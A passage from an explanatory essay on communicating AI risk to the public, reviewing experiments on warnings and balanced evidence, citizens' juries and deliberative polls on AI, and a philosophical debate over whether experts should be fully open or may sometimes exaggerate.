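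But the researchers did not test whether anyone's decisions about using a chatbot improved. They measured knowledge with only two questions and confidence with one. The risk cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and help with impairments, but had no clear effect on preferences about emotional companionship. Participants may have judged each use separately, or applied the warning only where the danger was easiest to imagine.

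### Including the evidence on the other side

A warning can also include evidence against it. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) tested the effect of this on 1,790 Americans, who read an alarming article about disinformation, a balanced one, or neither. Both articles cited the same three studies of its dangers, but the balanced one added three studies suggesting that false information reaches few people and has limited effects. The table shows how each article changed people's average answers on seven-point scales, compared with reading neither.

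| Topic | Alarming article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| How big a problem disinformation is | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 | No significant change |
| Satisfaction with American democracy | −0.19 | No significant change |

The alarming article may have had a small effect because most people were already worried. Those who read nothing rated the problem 5.6 out of 7 on average. The article's effects on support for restrictions and satisfaction with democracy were only just statistically significant. If they are real, a warning can affect political opinions as well as beliefs about the danger.

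The balanced article also played down disinformation more than its name suggests. In a preliminary test, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked a separate group how big a problem each article made disinformation seem. The alarming article scored 6.7 out of 7 and the balanced one 2.2, which is close to "no problem at all". Readers may have taken the balanced article as reassurance. Most had probably heard many warnings before, so the evidence of limited effects could also have been the only part that was new to them.

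We can't tell whether readers judged the evidence better, because the researchers measured only opinions. A fall of 0.81 points would be an improvement only if people had been too worried before. A two-sided conversation such as Soares's at Harvard raises the same difficulty, because opposing frames can cancel each other out even if nobody weighs them carefully.

Opposing evidence should still give a careful reader more information to weigh, but only an experiment that varied the strength of the arguments on both sides could show whether people compare them well.

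### Time to deliberate

All these messages take minutes to read or watch. Citizens' juries and deliberative polls give members of the public hours or days to study a subject, question experts and discuss it with one another. They also remove some of the time pressure that makes Ruth feel she has to take a side at once.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, describes two five-day citizens' juries on AI that researchers in Britain organised in 2019, with 18 members each. The jurors compared more accurate AI systems with less accurate ones that could better explain their decisions. They preferred accuracy for health care uses, such as diagnosing strokes, but thought explanations were at least as important for uses such as recruitment.

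The jurors distinguished between uses of AI and gave reasons for doing so, as people with independent judgement would, rather than simply deciding for or against AI as a whole. However, no comparison group answered the same questions without deliberating, so we can't tell how much the five days contributed. The organisers also had to choose the witnesses and write the scenarios, which gave them considerable influence over how the issues were framed.

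In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta, the owner of Facebook, held a deliberative poll about AI chatbots with 1,545 people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain. Participants answered questions before and after discussing the subject in small groups. In each country, a majority believed that AI had a positive impact. Meta develops AI, so people have as much reason to ask who chose the briefing materials as they do with ControlAI's sponsored videos.

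To find out whether participants have learnt to judge the subject better, organisers could ask them to explain the best argument against their own view. They could also ask half of a random sample to deliberate only after the final questionnaire, to serve as a comparison group.

Neither of these forums was about extinction. The closest example is the eight-week project in which sceptical and concerned forecasters learnt to summarise one another's arguments but hardly changed their estimates. If citizens did the same, a before-and-after poll would not show what they had learnt.

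### Whether openness can mislead

Of the methods described here, fact-checking, training people to recognise manipulation techniques and paying them for correct answers have some evidence of helping people tell reliable information from unreliable, though the evidence for the first two is disputed. Admitting uncertainty mainly has small effects on trust, and explaining mechanisms has not clearly changed trust or confidence. Presenting opposing evidence changes opinions, but no controlled experiment has yet tested whether deliberation about AI improves judgement. How open an expert should be therefore can't yet be settled by experiments, and researchers and philosophers also disagree about it on ethical grounds.

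Michael Blastland and colleagues, including van der Linden, argued for openness in *Five rules for evidence communication* (2020). They advised experts to inform people rather than persuade them, present evidence in a balanced way, disclose uncertainties, say how good the evidence is, and prepare audiences for misinformation. On this view, an expert succeeds when listeners understand the evidence, even if they choose differently from the expert.

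The philosopher Stephen John disagrees. He argued in 2018 that scientists have no general duty to be transparent, sincere or open. He holds that lay people can learn from a scientific institution without seeing how it reached its conclusions, if its claims meet scientific standards that they have good reason to accept. *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor, 2024) and *Glass Hospitals* (Almassi, 2025) both discuss his argument.

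Seeing this could even mislead them, because many people misunderstand how science works. They may expect scientists to welcome every challenge, for example, although a new theory sometimes needs stubborn supporters until there is enough evidence to test it. People who discover such stubbornness may stop trusting scientists who deserve it. John accepts that openness might eventually improve the public's understanding of science, but he thinks the immediate damage could be greater.

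John makes a similar argument about honesty. A shepherd who sees one wolf near the sheep might shout that there is a pack, because nobody would come for a single wolf. The villagers then overestimate the number of wolves, but they correctly believe that the sheep are in danger and come to save them. John thinks experts should be honest by default but may sometimes need to say what will be effective.

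Carrie Figdor, a philosopher and former journalist, replies that the shepherd treats the villagers' beliefs as tools. John himself objects to scientists making poorly supported claims for practical ends, because this disrespects their audience. Figdor thinks the same objection applies to the shepherd. She adds that scientific institutions now compete for trust with many other sources and cannot assume that people will defer to them. Openness is a way to earn that trust and to treat the public with respect.

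Ben Almassi is more sympathetic to John. He does not think experts should deceive anyone, but he argues that making information available is not enough, because lay people also need help interpreting it. An expert who publishes both the median and the mean from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is being transparent, but Ruth may not know why the two figures differ so much. An expert who also explains the difference helps her more than one who only publishes the numbers.

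However, interpretation gives experts more influence because they decide what to emphasise. Almassi borrows a test for this from the philosopher Annette Baier, who argued that trust is morally corrupt if it depends on something that would destroy the relationship once the trusting person found out. Ruth would probably forgive an expert for leaving out a minor technical dispute that would have taken an hour to explain, but she would be much less forgiving if she learnt that he had doubled his estimate of the danger to make her act.

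John's argument is also weaker for AI than for climate change, his main example. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports conclusions that scientists have reached together, so people who accept them without seeing the details will usually believe something well supported. No institution can report a similar consensus on extinction from AI. An expert who hides disagreement about that risk is asking people to trust one side of a dispute they may not know exists.

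The story of the shepherd also assumes that he is right about the danger and needs help only once. If the villagers find out that he exaggerated, they may take his next cry of "a pack" to mean one wolf, even if a pack has come.
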